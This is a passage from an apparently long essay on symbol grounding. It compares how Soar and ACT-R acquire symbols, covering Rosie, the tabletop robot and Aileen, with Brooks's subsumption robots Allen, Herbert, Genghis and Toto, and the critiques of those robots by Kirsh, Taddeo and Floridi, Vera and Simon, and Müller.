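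Blending comes closest to an exception. Instead of retrieving one chunk, ACT-R can combine all the chunks that match, averaging their values and giving more weight to those with higher activation. If a model had equally active memories of three mugs that were 8, 9 and 13 centimetres tall, a blended retrieval would give a height of 10 centimetres, which none of the remembered mugs had. Blending is a kind of generalisation, but it works on slots that the model already has.

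### Where perception hands over symbols

If learning only recombines symbols, they must come from somewhere else. The programmer writes some of them into the rules, and others enter working memory through perception.

In Soar, much of this happens in the spatial-visual system, which sits between the senses and working memory. It represents the surroundings as a set of objects with numerical positions, sizes and shapes. Soar's symbolic side does not receive all of these numbers. The agent queries the system for particular properties and relations, and the system returns the answers as symbols, for example that object o45 is to the left of object o65. Laird and colleagues call the set of predicates "task-independent and fixed in the architecture", so the agent's knowledge determines only which ones it requests.

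The spatial-visual system gives Soar abilities that a list of symbols would not. An agent can place an imagined object in the scene, move it and check whether it collides with anything. Laird also describes a robot arm that hid a red block from the camera as the arm moved. The agent kept its symbol for the block because it had knowledge of three-dimensional space and the permanence of objects. Laird and colleagues argue that such abilities free Soar from a weakness of purely symbolic systems, which are "prisoners to their symbolic abstractions". This is partly right, since the agent can go back to the geometry for details that its symbols left out, but it can only make the queries that the architecture's designers provided for.

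A small office robot shows how engineers can extend the arrangement. The robot had a laser range-finder that measured distances in 180 directions, and its tasks were to explore a building, move blocks of a given kind to a storage room, and patrol. At first, it used its real sensors only to avoid obstacles, and a simulation supplied the symbols for rooms, doors and objects. The team then added software that worked out the robot's path from its wheel and laser readings, detected doorways, and recognised when doorways seen from two different rooms were the same one. The robot could now build its own map, with tokens for rooms and doorways that no one had entered by hand. The category of doorway still came from the engineers, whose algorithms determined what counted as one.

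The same team built a component that did form categories without labelled examples. It watched objects move, sorted the observations into groups with distinct patterns of motion, such as a ball's motion before and after it hits the ground, and fitted a simple equation to each group. It then learned which spatial predicates, such as whether the ball was touching the ground, indicated which group applied. However, the component used the groups only to choose an equation for predicting motion. Soar's symbolic side planned in terms of changes to the fixed predicates, such as making contacting(robot, block1) true, so it had no token for falling that its rules could combine with other tokens.

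ACT-R's vision module has one buffer for where an object is and another for what it is. A rule directs attention to a location, and a chunk describing the object there appears in the "what" buffer. The module normally works with a special window on a computer screen, so it does not have to identify objects in camera images. Modellers use additional software to connect it to other tasks. SegMan, for example, converts the pixels on a screen into objects and symbols that a model can use. In a well-known model of driving, Dario Salvucci connected ACT-R to a car simulator and supplied it with knowledge of what other cars and lanes are.

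Ritter and his co-authors state that ACT-R, for the most part, "does not learn to recognize new visual icons". This matters little for ACT-R's usual purpose. An experimenter who studies how long adults take to do mental arithmetic, for example, can assume that the participants already recognise the digits. The modeller therefore defines the visual features instead of modelling how people learn them.

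### Teaching a robot "orange", "left of" and "store"

Soar's users have come closest to symbol acquisition with a robot arm at the University of Michigan. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which dates from 2012, in detail. The arm moved coloured foam blocks around a table with four areas marked as a pantry, a stove, a dishwasher and a garbage area. A depth camera viewed the table from above. A person typed sentences into a chat window and could click on a block to point it out.

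The engineers gave the robot an English grammar, a dictionary of parts of speech, and the knowledge that colour, size and shape are properties. They also gave it a way to measure each property, a fixed set of spatial relations, and three actions: pointing, picking up and putting down. The robot did not start with any particular colours, sizes or shapes, or with the meanings of the words it was to learn.

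When the instructor used an unfamiliar word such as "orange", the robot asked which property it described. When told it was a colour, the robot created a new internal token, for example c31, stored a link between the word and the token, and used the block as a training example. A classifier outside Soar's core compared the average colour of each new block with the stored examples and gave the block the token of the closest ones. The token's form was arbitrary, and so was its link to the word. If the instructor had used "red" for a shape, the robot would have learned that meaning instead.

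The robot learned prepositions by combining the spatial relations it already had. The instructor placed a square to the left of a circle and said so. The robot recorded every relation that held between them: the square was further left, level with the circle from front to back, and at the same height. This was too specific, so two more examples, with the square nearer the front and then nearer the back, taught the robot that front-to-back position did not matter. For "near", the robot instead learned a range of acceptable distances.

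To learn a verb, the robot needed a goal and an example. When told "Store the orange triangle", it first had to learn "orange". It then asked what the goal of storing was. The instructor described a location using the word "in", which the robot also had to learn before continuing. When the robot asked how to reach the goal, the instructor talked it through picking up the block and putting it down. The robot then used its episodic memory to recall the starting situation, simulated the steps, and worked out why they had led to the goal. Chunking turned that explanation into general rules for storing things.

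Laird and colleagues report informal tests of the same robot. After being taught words such as "red", "triangle" and "to the right of", it could answer questions like "Which is the blue rectangle?" about objects it had not seen before. Once it had learned "move" with a blue rectangle, it could move a red one.

Mohan and colleagues ran more systematic tests, correcting the robot whenever it made a mistake or did not know a word. These were the results, averaged over three runs:

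| What the robot learned | Examples needed, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four colours | 1 per colour | 100% correct |
| Two sizes | 1.5 per size | 100% correct |
| Four shapes | 12.9 per shape | 96% correct |
| Six prepositions | 3.17 per preposition | 94% of 144 cases correct |
| Commands with three new verbs | 1.26 per command | All test commands carried out correctly |

The colour result shows generalisation, because the robot needed only about one example of each colour to name the colours of the rest of the twelve blocks. The shape result is weaker, because with only twelve blocks the robot must have been corrected on the same ones several times. The verb tests were more demanding. After two examples of "move" with "to the right of", the robot could carry out all 64 possible versions of the command.

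The conditions were easy in other ways. Each block was a single colour, and the robot could learn only shapes with a distinctive outline from above. Mohan and colleagues assumed that the instructor would make no mistakes, and their learning methods could not cope well with wrong instructions. They also acknowledge that they could not teach the robot any word that its three kinds of measurement did not capture, which would rule out "heavy" and "rough".

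### Rosie and the analogical concept memory

The tabletop work became part of Rosie, a Soar agent that Laird's group has developed since 2011 and installed in the arm and several mobile robots. By 2022 Rosie had learned more than 60 games and puzzles from conversation, including noughts and crosses, sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. For each game it learned the goal, the legal moves, and terms such as "captured", whose meaning depends on the game. It had also learned to make deliveries and, in simulation, to patrol a building and raise the alarm when it found a fire.

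A camera can't detect captures in general, as it can the tabletop robot's colours and shapes. Rosie learned the term "captured" from an instructor who explained it in words the agent could already relate to the game. This gave Rosie a new category that it could recognise on the board and use to choose moves, but the category was a combination of older ones.

*Characterizing an Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model* (Mohan, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) added a memory to Soar that learns a concept by comparing examples and keeping what they have in common. The agent, Aileen, worked with simple objects on a simulated table. If a trainer described a red cylinder and the word "red" was new to Aileen, it created a token, RRed, and stored the object's properties as an example of it. If the next example was a red cube, the memory matched the two descriptions. Red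 occurred in both examples and received a probability of 1, while "cylinder" and "cube" occurred in one each and received 0.5. Only properties above 0.6 counted as part of the concept, so it included only the colour.

What the system learns depends heavily on the trainer's examples. If the memory stored two red cylinders and one red cube, "cylinder" would have a probability of two thirds and would become part of the meaning of "red". A later account of the system, *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (Mohan and Klenk, 2022), lists a "benevolent interactive trainer" among its assumptions.

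After every lesson, the researchers tested Aileen on five scenes that contained the concept being tested and five that did not. For five colours and four shapes, averaged over ten trials, Aileen recognised the concept in all five scenes by lesson 15 and never made an error on the scenes without it. It learned four spatial relations nearly as well but never reached a perfect score on them, which the researchers attribute to their simulator, where crowded objects sometimes pushed each other out of position.

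Aileen's concept memory was more flexible than the tabletop robot's methods, since one mechanism handled colours, spatial relations and actions. But more of its perception was built in. Before the lessons began, engineers had trained a neural network on 12,000 labelled images to recognise the four shapes, and had given the system a fixed list of five colours. The vision module already labelled red objects CVRed when Aileen first heard the word "red", so Aileen only had to learn that the word went with CVRed and not with the other properties present. The tabletop robot had to learn from examples which colours counted as red.

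### The case for starting with symbols

Symbolic architectures use symbols for good reasons. Newell and colleagues listed the use of symbols and abstractions among the things any architecture for human thought must support. Laird argues that symbols leave out the details of perception, which makes reasoning more efficient and more general, and that an agent can inspect its symbols and use them to communicate. Laird and colleagues report that when the office robot planned in terms of rooms and doorways rather than individual turns and movements, the number of possible plans fell by orders of magnitude.

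Soar agents have also done a great deal with the symbols their programmers supplied. The largest, TacAir-Soar, had more than 8,000 rules. In the 1990s it flew simulated planes on all the tactical missions that American military pilots fly, changed the plan in mid-flight when necessary and communicated in standard military language. It would probably have gained little by inventing its own symbols for things like runways.

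On this view, perception is a separate job for a module. Soar keeps its symbolic and spatial representations apart so that engineers can optimise each one, and specialised perception can be added without changing the rest of the system, as with the office robot's mapping software. Laird's account of meaning fits this division. He holds that a symbol gets its meaning from how the agent derives it from perception, connects it with other symbols and uses it to reason and act. The tabletop robot's token for "orange" has a meaning in this sense, although the robot needed a teacher to learn it. A simple classifier added outside Soar's core made this possible, so the defender can reasonably claim that the missing ability is an engineering problem and not a flaw in the approach.

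Soar has no general way of detecting that its symbols are inadequate. An impasse occurs when the rules do not determine what to do. If a heavy block and a light one produce the same symbols, the same rules match both, and Soar chooses without reaching an impasse. A failed lift might show that something was wrong. IMPROV, a Soar system from 1995, detected when its knowledge of what actions do conflicted with what it observed, and corrected that knowledge. But a robot that can correct its rules still needs some way to measure weight before it can tell the blocks apart. The tabletop robot depended on its instructor, since it looked for a new colour category only after someone had used a word it did not know.

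In 2012 Laird and his colleagues wrote that they had no general theory of how perception could adapt to turn "noisy pixels" into objects, categories and relations. In his 2022 review, he rated Soar "yes" for using symbols but only "partial" for learning from its environment. He listed general learning of perceptual categories among the abilities still missing, and wrote that "Soar does not have innate capabilities for learning perceptual categories." He added that Rosie gets little further without close human guidance, and in particular cannot learn new abstract symbolic concepts on its own. After 40 years of work on Soar, he thought that something essential was still missing.

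Some of his group's projects aimed to address the gap. In one, which had just begun in 2022, an agent was to learn to play Atari video games, with the spatial-visual system extended to process the pixels on the screen. The plan included a language the agent could use to control what the system extracted from the pixels. This would give the agent more freedom than a fixed list of predicates, though how much would depend on what the language could express.

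### Soar and ACT-R on the five conditions

The scores depend on whether a learned classifier is part of the system and on what it already recognises:

| Condition | Soar or ACT-R with supplied perception | Tabletop robot learning "orange" | Aileen learning "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | No, except as combinations of existing symbols | Yes, within the colour measurements supplied | No, the vision module already had the category |
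| Recognisable | Only what the perception module can identify | Yes | Yes, through the vision module |
| Usable in absence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combinable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effective | Yes, for tasks that the supplied symbols suit | Yes, with foam blocks | Yes, in simulation |

Symbolic architectures are strongest on the conditions that concern how a system uses a symbol once it has one. A Soar agent can search its episodic memory for the last time it saw a blue block, which requires a token for blue that is available when no blue block is in sight. It can use the same token in a goal, a plan or an answer to a question. ACT-R's chunks and rules let it represent absent things and combine symbols in much the same way.

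The architectures usually fail on newness, and the learned prepositions are a borderline case. No one programmed the meaning of "left of" into the tabletop robot, so in one sense it is new. But once the robot had learned to ignore front-to-back position, that meaning was hardly more than the built-in relation of being further left, with a word attached. There is a stronger case that "near" is new, because the robot worked out for itself how close two objects had to be to count as near.

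"Orange" passes all five conditions, a better result than the usual criticism of symbolic architectures suggests. It still falls short of Steels's stricter standard, because a person chose the category and the word. The engineers also decided in advance what the robot could measure. The same limits would apply to the kitchen robot if it used these methods. An instructor could teach it the word "mug" if mugs had a distinctive outline from above. But a mug has much the same outline when it is upside down, so the robot could never learn from the outline alone which mugs were ready to be filled.

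## Behaviour-based robots, and whether reacting to the world yields symbols

The engineers who built the tabletop robot decided in advance what it could measure, and therefore which differences between objects it could learn about. Brooks thought that such decisions were the hard part of intelligence, and that researchers had been making them for their programs. His example was a standard puzzle in which a monkey has to use a box to reach some bananas. Programs that solved it started from a description containing boxes, bananas and a relation for one thing being above another. Whoever wrote that description had already looked at the scene and picked out the few facts that mattered. A program that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would have needed different facts.

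Most researchers expected that a vision system would one day produce such descriptions from camera images. Brooks doubted that a single general description existed, because experiments on human perception suggested that people actively look for what their current task requires. If he was right, researchers who left perception for later were also leaving out how a creature works out what is worth noticing.

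### The physical grounding hypothesis

Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis as an alternative to the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world. In practice, a robot had to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, without typed input or output.

Brooks summed up the approach in the slogan that "the world is its own best model". A stored map of an office becomes wrong when somebody moves a chair, but a robot that measures its distance from the chair several times a second has no map to correct. This works only if the robot senses the right things often enough. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) examines how far the approach could go. He describes Brooks's challenge as the idea that 97 per cent of human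 activity needs no concepts and uses the kind of control that insects have.

Brooks supported the hypothesis with an argument from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but the immediate predecessors of the great apes appeared 18 million years ago, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. Since the abilities to move and sense in a changing world took most of that time to evolve, he inferred that they were the difficult part, and that language and reasoning were fairly simple to add.

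Brooks acknowledged that the same dates could support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps progress sped up because symbols had appeared, in which case researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. Kirsh similarly suggests that language let people store what they had learned and teach it to others, and that culture transmits information much faster than genes do. Brooks replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones because their symbols did not fit their sensors and motors. This is a good reason to ground symbols rather than do without them, and Brooks himself wrote that grounding supplies the constraints that make symbols "truly useful".

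### How the subsumption architecture works

A subsumption program is a network of small finite state machines connected by wires. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by set rules. Brooks added timers and a few registers, which are small stores for numbers. An arriving message overwrites the contents of the register that receives it. A message or an expired timer can make the machine change state. Depending on its state, the machine waits for an event, tests its registers to choose its next state, or calculates and sends out a result. Some machines take in sensor readings and some send commands to motors. No machine can read another's registers.

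The designer fixes the wires when building the network. The messages are small numbers, typically 8 or 16 bits long, but only one bit on some robots. The machines don't wait for one another, and Brooks mentions that a machine commonly sent ten messages for every one the receiver examined. This does no harm if only the latest sensor reading matters.

Designers add abilities in layers. They build and debug a layer that connects sensing to action, leave it alone, and then add another. A new layer influences the existing ones by tapping their wires, which it can do in two ways:

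- Inhibition: a message on the new wire blocks all messages on the old wire for a short time.
- Suppression: a message on the new wire blocks the old messages and takes their place, so the receiving machine handles it as if it had come from the usual sender.

On most of the MIT robots, a clock ticked every 0.04 seconds and a wire could carry at most one message per tick. Each inhibiting or suppressing message took effect for two ticks, so an upper layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it broke down or had nothing to send, the lower layer's signals got through again within 0.08 seconds and the robot fell back on its simpler behaviour.

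### Allen's three layers

Allen had sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes, and it tracked its own travel from the turning of its wheels. Its bottom layer prevented collisions by treating each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance, and adding the forces together.

Suppose the strength of each push is 1/d², where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. An obstacle 1 metre straight ahead pushes Allen backward with a strength of 1, and an obstacle 2 metres to the left pushes it to the right with 0.25. The combined force points about 14 degrees (arctan 0.25) to the right of straight back, so Allen would turn about 166 degrees to its right and drive that way.

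Allen ignored forces below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.1, a person would have to come within about 3.2 metres before the robot reacted. In practice, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then hurried away. A separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front of it while it was moving forward.

The next layer, wander, generated a random heading about every ten seconds and added it to the forces from obstacles. Suppose Allen is in the same position and the new heading points left with a strength of 1. The obstacle on the left reduces this to 0.75, and the obstacle ahead still pushes backward with a strength of 1. The total now points about 37 degrees to the left of straight back, so the command changes from a 166-degree right turn to a 143-degree left turn. The wander layer suppresses the old command, so the machine that turns the robot receives the new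 one instead. Obstacle avoidance still works because its forces are part of the sum. If Allen came within 1 metre of an object directly on its left, that object's push would cancel the wander force. The halt reflex worked as before.

The top layer chose a distant place and made the robot head towards it. It suppressed the wander layer's heading, but obstacles could still push the robot off course. The lower layers sent no message about the obstacle or the detour, so the top layer had to detect the change from the robot's measured travel. Suppose the place is 5 metres to the north, and Allen goes round a chair and ends up 2 metres north and 1 metre east of where it started. The place is now 3 metres north and 1 metre west, so the top layer sends a new heading, about 18 degrees west of north.

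Brooks described such behaviour as emerging from the interaction of simpler parts. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, objects that Allen's obstacle avoidance did not emerge, because its makers designed the repulsive forces to produce it. The objection is fair for avoidance, but a detour round a chair is a better example of emergence, since none of the machines plans one.

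### Herbert and Genghis

The robot Herbert's task was to wander around offices, collect empty drinks cans from people's desks and take them back to where it had started. Jonathan Connell programmed it so that it stored nothing for longer than three seconds and its behaviours exchanged no messages. Each behaviour received sensor readings and sent commands to a network that resolved conflicts between them using fixed priorities.

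A laser system found objects shaped like cans and steered the robot until its arm was in line with one. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped, without receiving any signal that the arm was in line with a can. Sensors on the arm located the can and guided the hand until there was a finger on each side. The can then interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, which made them close, and once they had closed the arm pulled back.

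This is why a person could hand Herbert a can. The can broke the beam, the fingers closed and the arm retracted, just as they would have if the robot had found the can on a desk. The hand's control system did not need an earlier message that there was a can ahead. If it had, the hand would not have closed on the offered can.

Herbert also used its hand as a memory. It navigated by rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left", and the distance between its fingers determined which set of rules it followed. When its hand was empty, it followed the rules for searching, and when it held a can, it followed rules that took it back the way it had come. It had no map or plan, though it seemed to an observer to have both.

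Brooks reports that Herbert found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours. Herbert performed the whole task, from search to return, in one final demonstration. The tests therefore give good evidence of the separate skills but little evidence of the complete task. The hardware was the weakest part, because its chips worked loose after 15 minutes or less on average.

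Herbert did not acquire a symbol for cans. Its engineers chose the category when they programmed the laser system to look for can shapes. The hand did not use the category, since its fingers closed when anything broke the beam between them. When no can was in sight or in its grip, nothing in Herbert represented one.

Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, used the same method for walking. Its layers let it stand up, walk without sensing anything, adjust to rough ground using force sensors, lift its legs over obstacles, and follow people by their body heat. It had 12 motors and no central model of its body, or even of a single leg. The builders added each new layer without changing the network that already worked.

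Brooks and his colleague Pattie Maes also programmed an early six-legged robot to learn to walk. Behaviours on each leg kept track of what the others were doing, and a switch on the robot's belly signalled a fall. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, the robot walked in the alternating tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward. The robot had all its behaviours from the start and learned when to use each one, which resembles the learning in Soar that adjusts preferences between operators.

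### Toto's map

Toto is the strongest challenge to the view that behaviour-based robots can only react. Brooks describes how Maja Mataric programmed it to explore offices and build a map using 12 sonar sensors and a compass. Its lower layers steered it along walls and corridors without collisions, and another layer recognised types of landmark, such as walls, corridors and clutter.

The map consisted of identical behaviours, each a small group of finite state machines that did nothing at first. When Toto came to a new landmark, an unused behaviour allocated itself to that landmark. Toto then activated links between the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. As the robot moved, the behaviour for its current place became the most active. Mataric later added expectations about which landmark should come next, so that Toto could recover after getting lost. She also added a rough estimate of position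 from the compass, which helped Toto distinguish similar places.

A person could send Toto to a place by pressing a button. The behaviour for that place sent out a signal, which spread from neighbour to neighbour and added up the distance on the way. If the signal reached Toto's current place by a 7-metre route through a corridor and an 11-metre route past some clutter, Toto would head for the corridor. When it arrived, the behaviour for the corridor became the active one and received its own recommendation about where to go next. No component held the whole route. If two places were sending signals at once, Toto went to the nearer one.

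Brooks concluded that robots like Toto could have goals, plans and expectations without symbols. On the five conditions, Toto does better than Allen or Herbert:

- New: partly. No one entered the places by hand, and which behaviour took which place was a matter of chance. But engineers supplied the types of landmark, and each place is an individual, not a category.
- Recognisable: partly. Toto could recognise the same corridor on a later visit, and could recognise another corridor as a corridor, but it was only the individual place that it had learned.
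- Usable in absence: yes. The behaviour for a distant place could guide the robot before that place was in range of its sensors.
- Combinable: no, apart from the links between neighbours.
- Effective: yes, for getting from one landmark to another.

Like a name, Toto's behaviour 7 does not resemble the corridor it stands for, and another behaviour could have stood for that corridor instead. Toto's behaviours are similar to the anchors that the patrolling robot created for rubbish bins, except that they stand for places. But a name is useful because it can go into many statements, and behaviour 7 could only be the robot's current place, a neighbour of behaviour 8 or a destination, because the designers had wired in no other roles. Toto could not represent that the corridor was blocked, or that a corridor lay between two rooms it had not visited.

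### What fixed wires rule out

Toto's failure to combine symbols would not have troubled Brooks, who in 1991 described his architectures as having "no manipulable representations, no symbols". He added that the messages on the wires had no meaning of their own, and that their effect depended on how the designer had built the sender and the receiver. He was denying that his robots had acquired symbols, though he had more reason than anyone to claim that they had. Whether a robot of this type could acquire them depends on what the architecture permits.

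The fixed wires are the main obstacle. The kitchen robot needs to use its token K7 in "K7 in the sink", in "no K7 on the table" and in new combinations. Soar can copy a token into any of these structures. In a subsumption network, a signal's effect depends on where its wire goes, so a designer would have to add wires for each new relation. Brooks acknowledged that pointers and data structures that a program can manipulate are "very hard to implement" in such a network. He noted that a large enough network could in principle compute anything a computer can, but that using one to imitate an ordinary computer would hardly be in the spirit of the approach. Toto's map had a similar limit, since it could hold only as many places as there were spare behaviours.

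Newness is a problem too. A robot that learned to recognise mugs would need a new recogniser connected to the right actions, which in this architecture means a new behaviour. In 1990 Brooks listed four problems that his approach had to solve soon:

- how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together
- how to combine information from different senses when a task really requires it
- how to automate the building of connections between behaviours
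- how to automate the building of behaviours, or at least their modification

A year later he reported that his group's robots had learned maps, calibrated their own sensors and motors, and learned how existing behaviours should interact. None had learned a new behaviour, which is the kind of thing a new symbol would need, and an attempt to produce one by simulated evolution had failed.

### Kirsh on concepts

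Kirsh accepted much of Brooks's case. He thought that a great deal of skilled activity depends on knowing where to look, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Any piece that fits can go in immediately, no correct move spoils a later one, and an expert needs to check only a few features of each piece. A robot might likewise recognise doors by their top right and bottom left corners, as long as it stayed upright and the type of door didn't change. He expected "nothing but good" to come from finding out how far such methods could go.

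Kirsh's objection concerned concepts. He argues that to have the concept of red, a creature must be able to find what red things have in common and treat it as an item that combines with others, so that it can consider whether an apple is red or whether some paint might be. He calls this the capacity to predicate, and thinks that human infants soon acquire it, that dogs may have elements of it, and that praying mantises certainly lack it. It involves much the same abilities as the requirement that a symbol be recognisable, combinable and usable when the thing it stands for is absent.

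Kirsh uses a coffee cup to show what a robot loses without concepts. A robot that picks up Coke cans by detecting a streak of red and a shiny round surface can't use those features to pick up a coffee cup, even though the two tasks are much the same. Engineers could add a layer for cups and another for the next object, until the system became too complicated and somebody redesigned it. But then the engineers, rather than the robot, would have learned how cans and cups are similar. A robot that represented both as graspable containers could transfer the skill without their help.

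He lists several activities that the current scene cannot determine:

- anticipating what other agents will do
- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
- following advice or a recipe
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activity, including much of language

When someone makes tea for guests, perception can control the pouring and stirring, but the number of cups depends on how many people are in the next room, and the arrangement of the tray depends on what still has to go on it. Kirsh also describes a person who hears that a friend has broken both legs in a car accident. The person now expects to see somebody on crutches, and will therefore recognise the friend from a distance. A robot whose behaviour depends only on what it senses has no expectations that such news could change.

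Kirsh submitted the paper in 1987, before Toto existed. He doubted that a robot without representations could find its way back through places it had visited, because it would have to recognise the same thing from a different side. Toto did this with a compass, expectations and a map. The map was a representation, but Brooks argued that it was neither central nor symbolic. Toto does not address Kirsh's objection about transfer to new objects.

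Kirsh shows that concepts are useful and, in places, that people probably cannot do without them, but he does not explain how a creature acquires them. In a footnote he admits that treating the manipulation of symbols as proof of having concepts "begs the question of symbol grounding". He also allows that an architecture might predicate without containing anything that looks like a symbol. His argument therefore counts against robots that only react, but would not count against a more elaborate network that had somehow learned to combine what it detected.

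### A proper name or a predicate

Taddeo and Floridi denied that such a robot could acquire even one general term. They discussed Kismet, an expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT. Paulina Varshavskaya had given it behaviours that used speech as another way to get something, so it could use words without an internal dictionary. To teach it "green", a trainer showed it a green object while saying the word, and then hid the object. The trainer returned the object only if Kismet looked for it and made a sound like "green".

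Kismet could learn this link, but Taddeo and Floridi argued that the word would work as a proper name. A person can call a black dog "Blackie" without applying the name to every black thing. If Kismet were shown several green objects, they said, it would pick out only the one it already knew, since a robot without representations cannot connect a word to a category. They also objected that the trainer had supplied the meaning, which breaks their zero semantical commitment condition. Müller extends their conclusion to Brooks's architecture in general and uses it to reject the idea that such robots could ground a system of symbols.

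The argument is weaker than it looks because Taddeo and Floridi were predicting what Kismet would do and did not report a test. Many detectors respond to a whole class without any stored description of it. Brooks describes a robot that followed moving objects by switching between two unreliable visual processes, one tracking a blob and one detecting motion. It chased a dragged rubbish bin, a plastic flamingo, a mug, and even a toy car and a notebook the same colour as the floor. Its program included no concept of an object. If Kismet's detector had responded to colour alone, and the word had become linked to that response, every green thing would have prompted the word.

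Whether the robot learns a name for one thing or a label for many thus depends on its detector. But a label that cannot be used in a statement such as "the cup is green and the plate is not" is still only part of what Harnad called an inert taxonomy. So Taddeo and Floridi are right that the robot lacks predicates, but it lacks them because it cannot combine what it detects, and this would be true even if it generalised perfectly.

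### Brooks's replies

Brooks's first defence was his report that physically grounded robots soon had no need of traditional symbols. The robots support this claim for avoiding people, collecting cans and walking on rough ground. But building them gave little evidence about the activities on Kirsh's list, because none of the robots attempted to make tea or take advice.

Brooks also asked for patience. People often pointed out something his robots could not do and concluded that robots needed symbols after all. He thought this unfair, because nobody complains that a medical program cannot climb mountains, and an elephant has intelligence worth studying even though it does not play chess. Researchers who used symbols had worked in steps, and he wanted the same freedom. He admitted that both sides were relying on hope. Traditional researchers had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds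 and expected their results to extend to complicated ones. His own group had shown simple tasks in complicated worlds and expected its results to extend to harder tasks.

This is a reasonable request, but it gives no reason to think that the steps lead to symbols. In 1990 Brooks called the two approaches "somewhat complementary" and set aside the question of combining them. By 1991 some people had suggested that he secretly knew a hybrid was necessary, which he denied. He believed that his approach could explain all of human intelligence, and that thought and consciousness would emerge as robots dealt with more complex worlds. He called this an empirical question, which was fair, but he did not explain how they would emerge.

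### Were the robots symbol systems all along?

Herbert Simon, who had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Newell, and Alonso Vera argued that Brooks's robots already used symbols. In *Situated Action* (1993), they define symbols as patterns that a system can compare, judge the same or different, and use to access something else. Brooks's robot Allen turned sonar readings into a map of distances and directions, processed the map, and produced motor commands. Vera and Simon therefore called Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

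They may be right by this definition, but it is very broad. It does not require that tokens combine into statements or that the rules be explicit, so it drops the distinction Harnad used to exclude the metal-strip thermostat. The reply also does not explain how a system acquires symbols. If the number on Allen's wire is a symbol for an obstacle, Allen's designers supplied it, just as Shakey's designers supplied inroom.

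Vera and Simon are more convincing when they argue that a symbolic program can be reactive. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by keeping a list of goals in memory, and fails if somebody moves a disk partway through. Another checks the pegs before each move. It finds the largest disk that is not yet in its final place and moves it if it can. If something is in the way, moving the largest blocking disk becomes its new goal. This program needs no list and can continue after any interruption, yet it consists entirely of production rules. Either kind of architecture can therefore let the world serve as its model.

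Vera and Simon doubted that Brooks's own version would extend far. If an experimenter carries a chimpanzee to hidden food by a roundabout route, in an area it knows, the chimpanzee will later go there directly. This seems to require a lasting representation that the animal can use to work out something new. Toto's ability to choose the shortest route through links it had recorded is more limited. They also mention mobile robots similar to Brooks's that worked well inside buildings but failed badly outdoors, so their engineers had to rethink the task.

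Müller reached almost the opposite conclusion from Vera and Simon. He argued that neither traditional programs nor Brooks's robots contain representations in any interesting sense. He illustrated this with a joke from a club in Australia, where a rock hangs from a tree beside a sign explaining that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if it is swinging, it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather, but only for people who read it. Similarly, a number in a computer that programmers call a location looks like a representation to them, but the name makes no difference to the machine.

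According to Müller, the rejection of central control is what remains of Brooks's proposal. Brooks's robots have no place where a model of the world comes together and a single process decides what to do. Müller thinks this may be the valuable part, since much of cognitive science has also been moving away from the idea of an inner agent that inspects representations. He suspects that a conscious system would need central control, but sees no proof that an intelligent one would.

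If Müller is right about this, it also explains why the robots do so badly on combination. For "can" and "in the hand" to form a statement, both must be available to the same process, and Herbert's designer made sure they never were. Müller overlooks this difference in claiming that the two kinds of system are equally free of representations. Soar's tokens may mean nothing to Soar, but it can combine them in working memory to form new structures. There may be ways to bring tokens together without central control, but Brooks's robots didn't have one.

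### What became of the programme

In 1990 Brooks wrote that if his strategy failed to convince "arm chair philosophers", its engineering would at least change the world. That year he co-founded iRobot with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis as a student. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002. Early models cleaned floors by wandering, following walls and turning away from obstacles, without the maps of the room that later models make.

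Commercial robots rarely use subsumption throughout. Müller gives three reasons from a standard artificial intelligence textbook. The approach fails when a robot has to combine sensor data over time in complicated ways, giving the robot a different task is difficult, and engineers struggle to understand the finished system when many simple machines interact. Most designs keep a reactive layer at the bottom and put planning above it. Brooks had dismissed this arrangement in 1991, arguing that it only postpones the limits of the reasoning system.

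Müller also wondered in 2007 why Brooks had said so little about his programme since the early 1990s, and whether he had given it up. Brooks had in fact changed its scale. In 1993 his group began to build Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso but no legs. The group reasoned that human intelligence depends on having a humanlike body and dealing with other people, so a robot with both might develop more as an infant does. Cog learned to reach towards things it could see, and it could turn a crank and play with a Slinky spring. It did not develop language or reasoning, and Brooks had still not made the progress from insect-like robots to human thought that he had asked for time to make.

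Brooks has continued to argue that people underestimate sensing. In September 2025 he published the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, about companies that hope to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by training neural networks on videos of people at work. He objected that videos do not record touch, which human dexterity depends on. He added that machine learning had succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had first found good ways to convert them into data, and that no one had done the same for touch. He had similarly complained that, in the monkey and bananas problem, people had done a difficult part of the work before the program started.

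## The argument that symbols must be grounded in sensorimotor experience

Brooks objected to particular cases in which people had done a machine's perceiving for it. A more general argument holds that a machine's symbols can mean nothing to the machine unless some of them are tied to its own sensing and acting. Harnad gave the argument its best-known form, which has five steps:

1. A symbol system works on the form of its tokens alone.
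2. Form alone does not fix what a token means for the system.
3. Defining a token leads only to more tokens.
4. So some tokens must get their meaning from something that is not a symbol.
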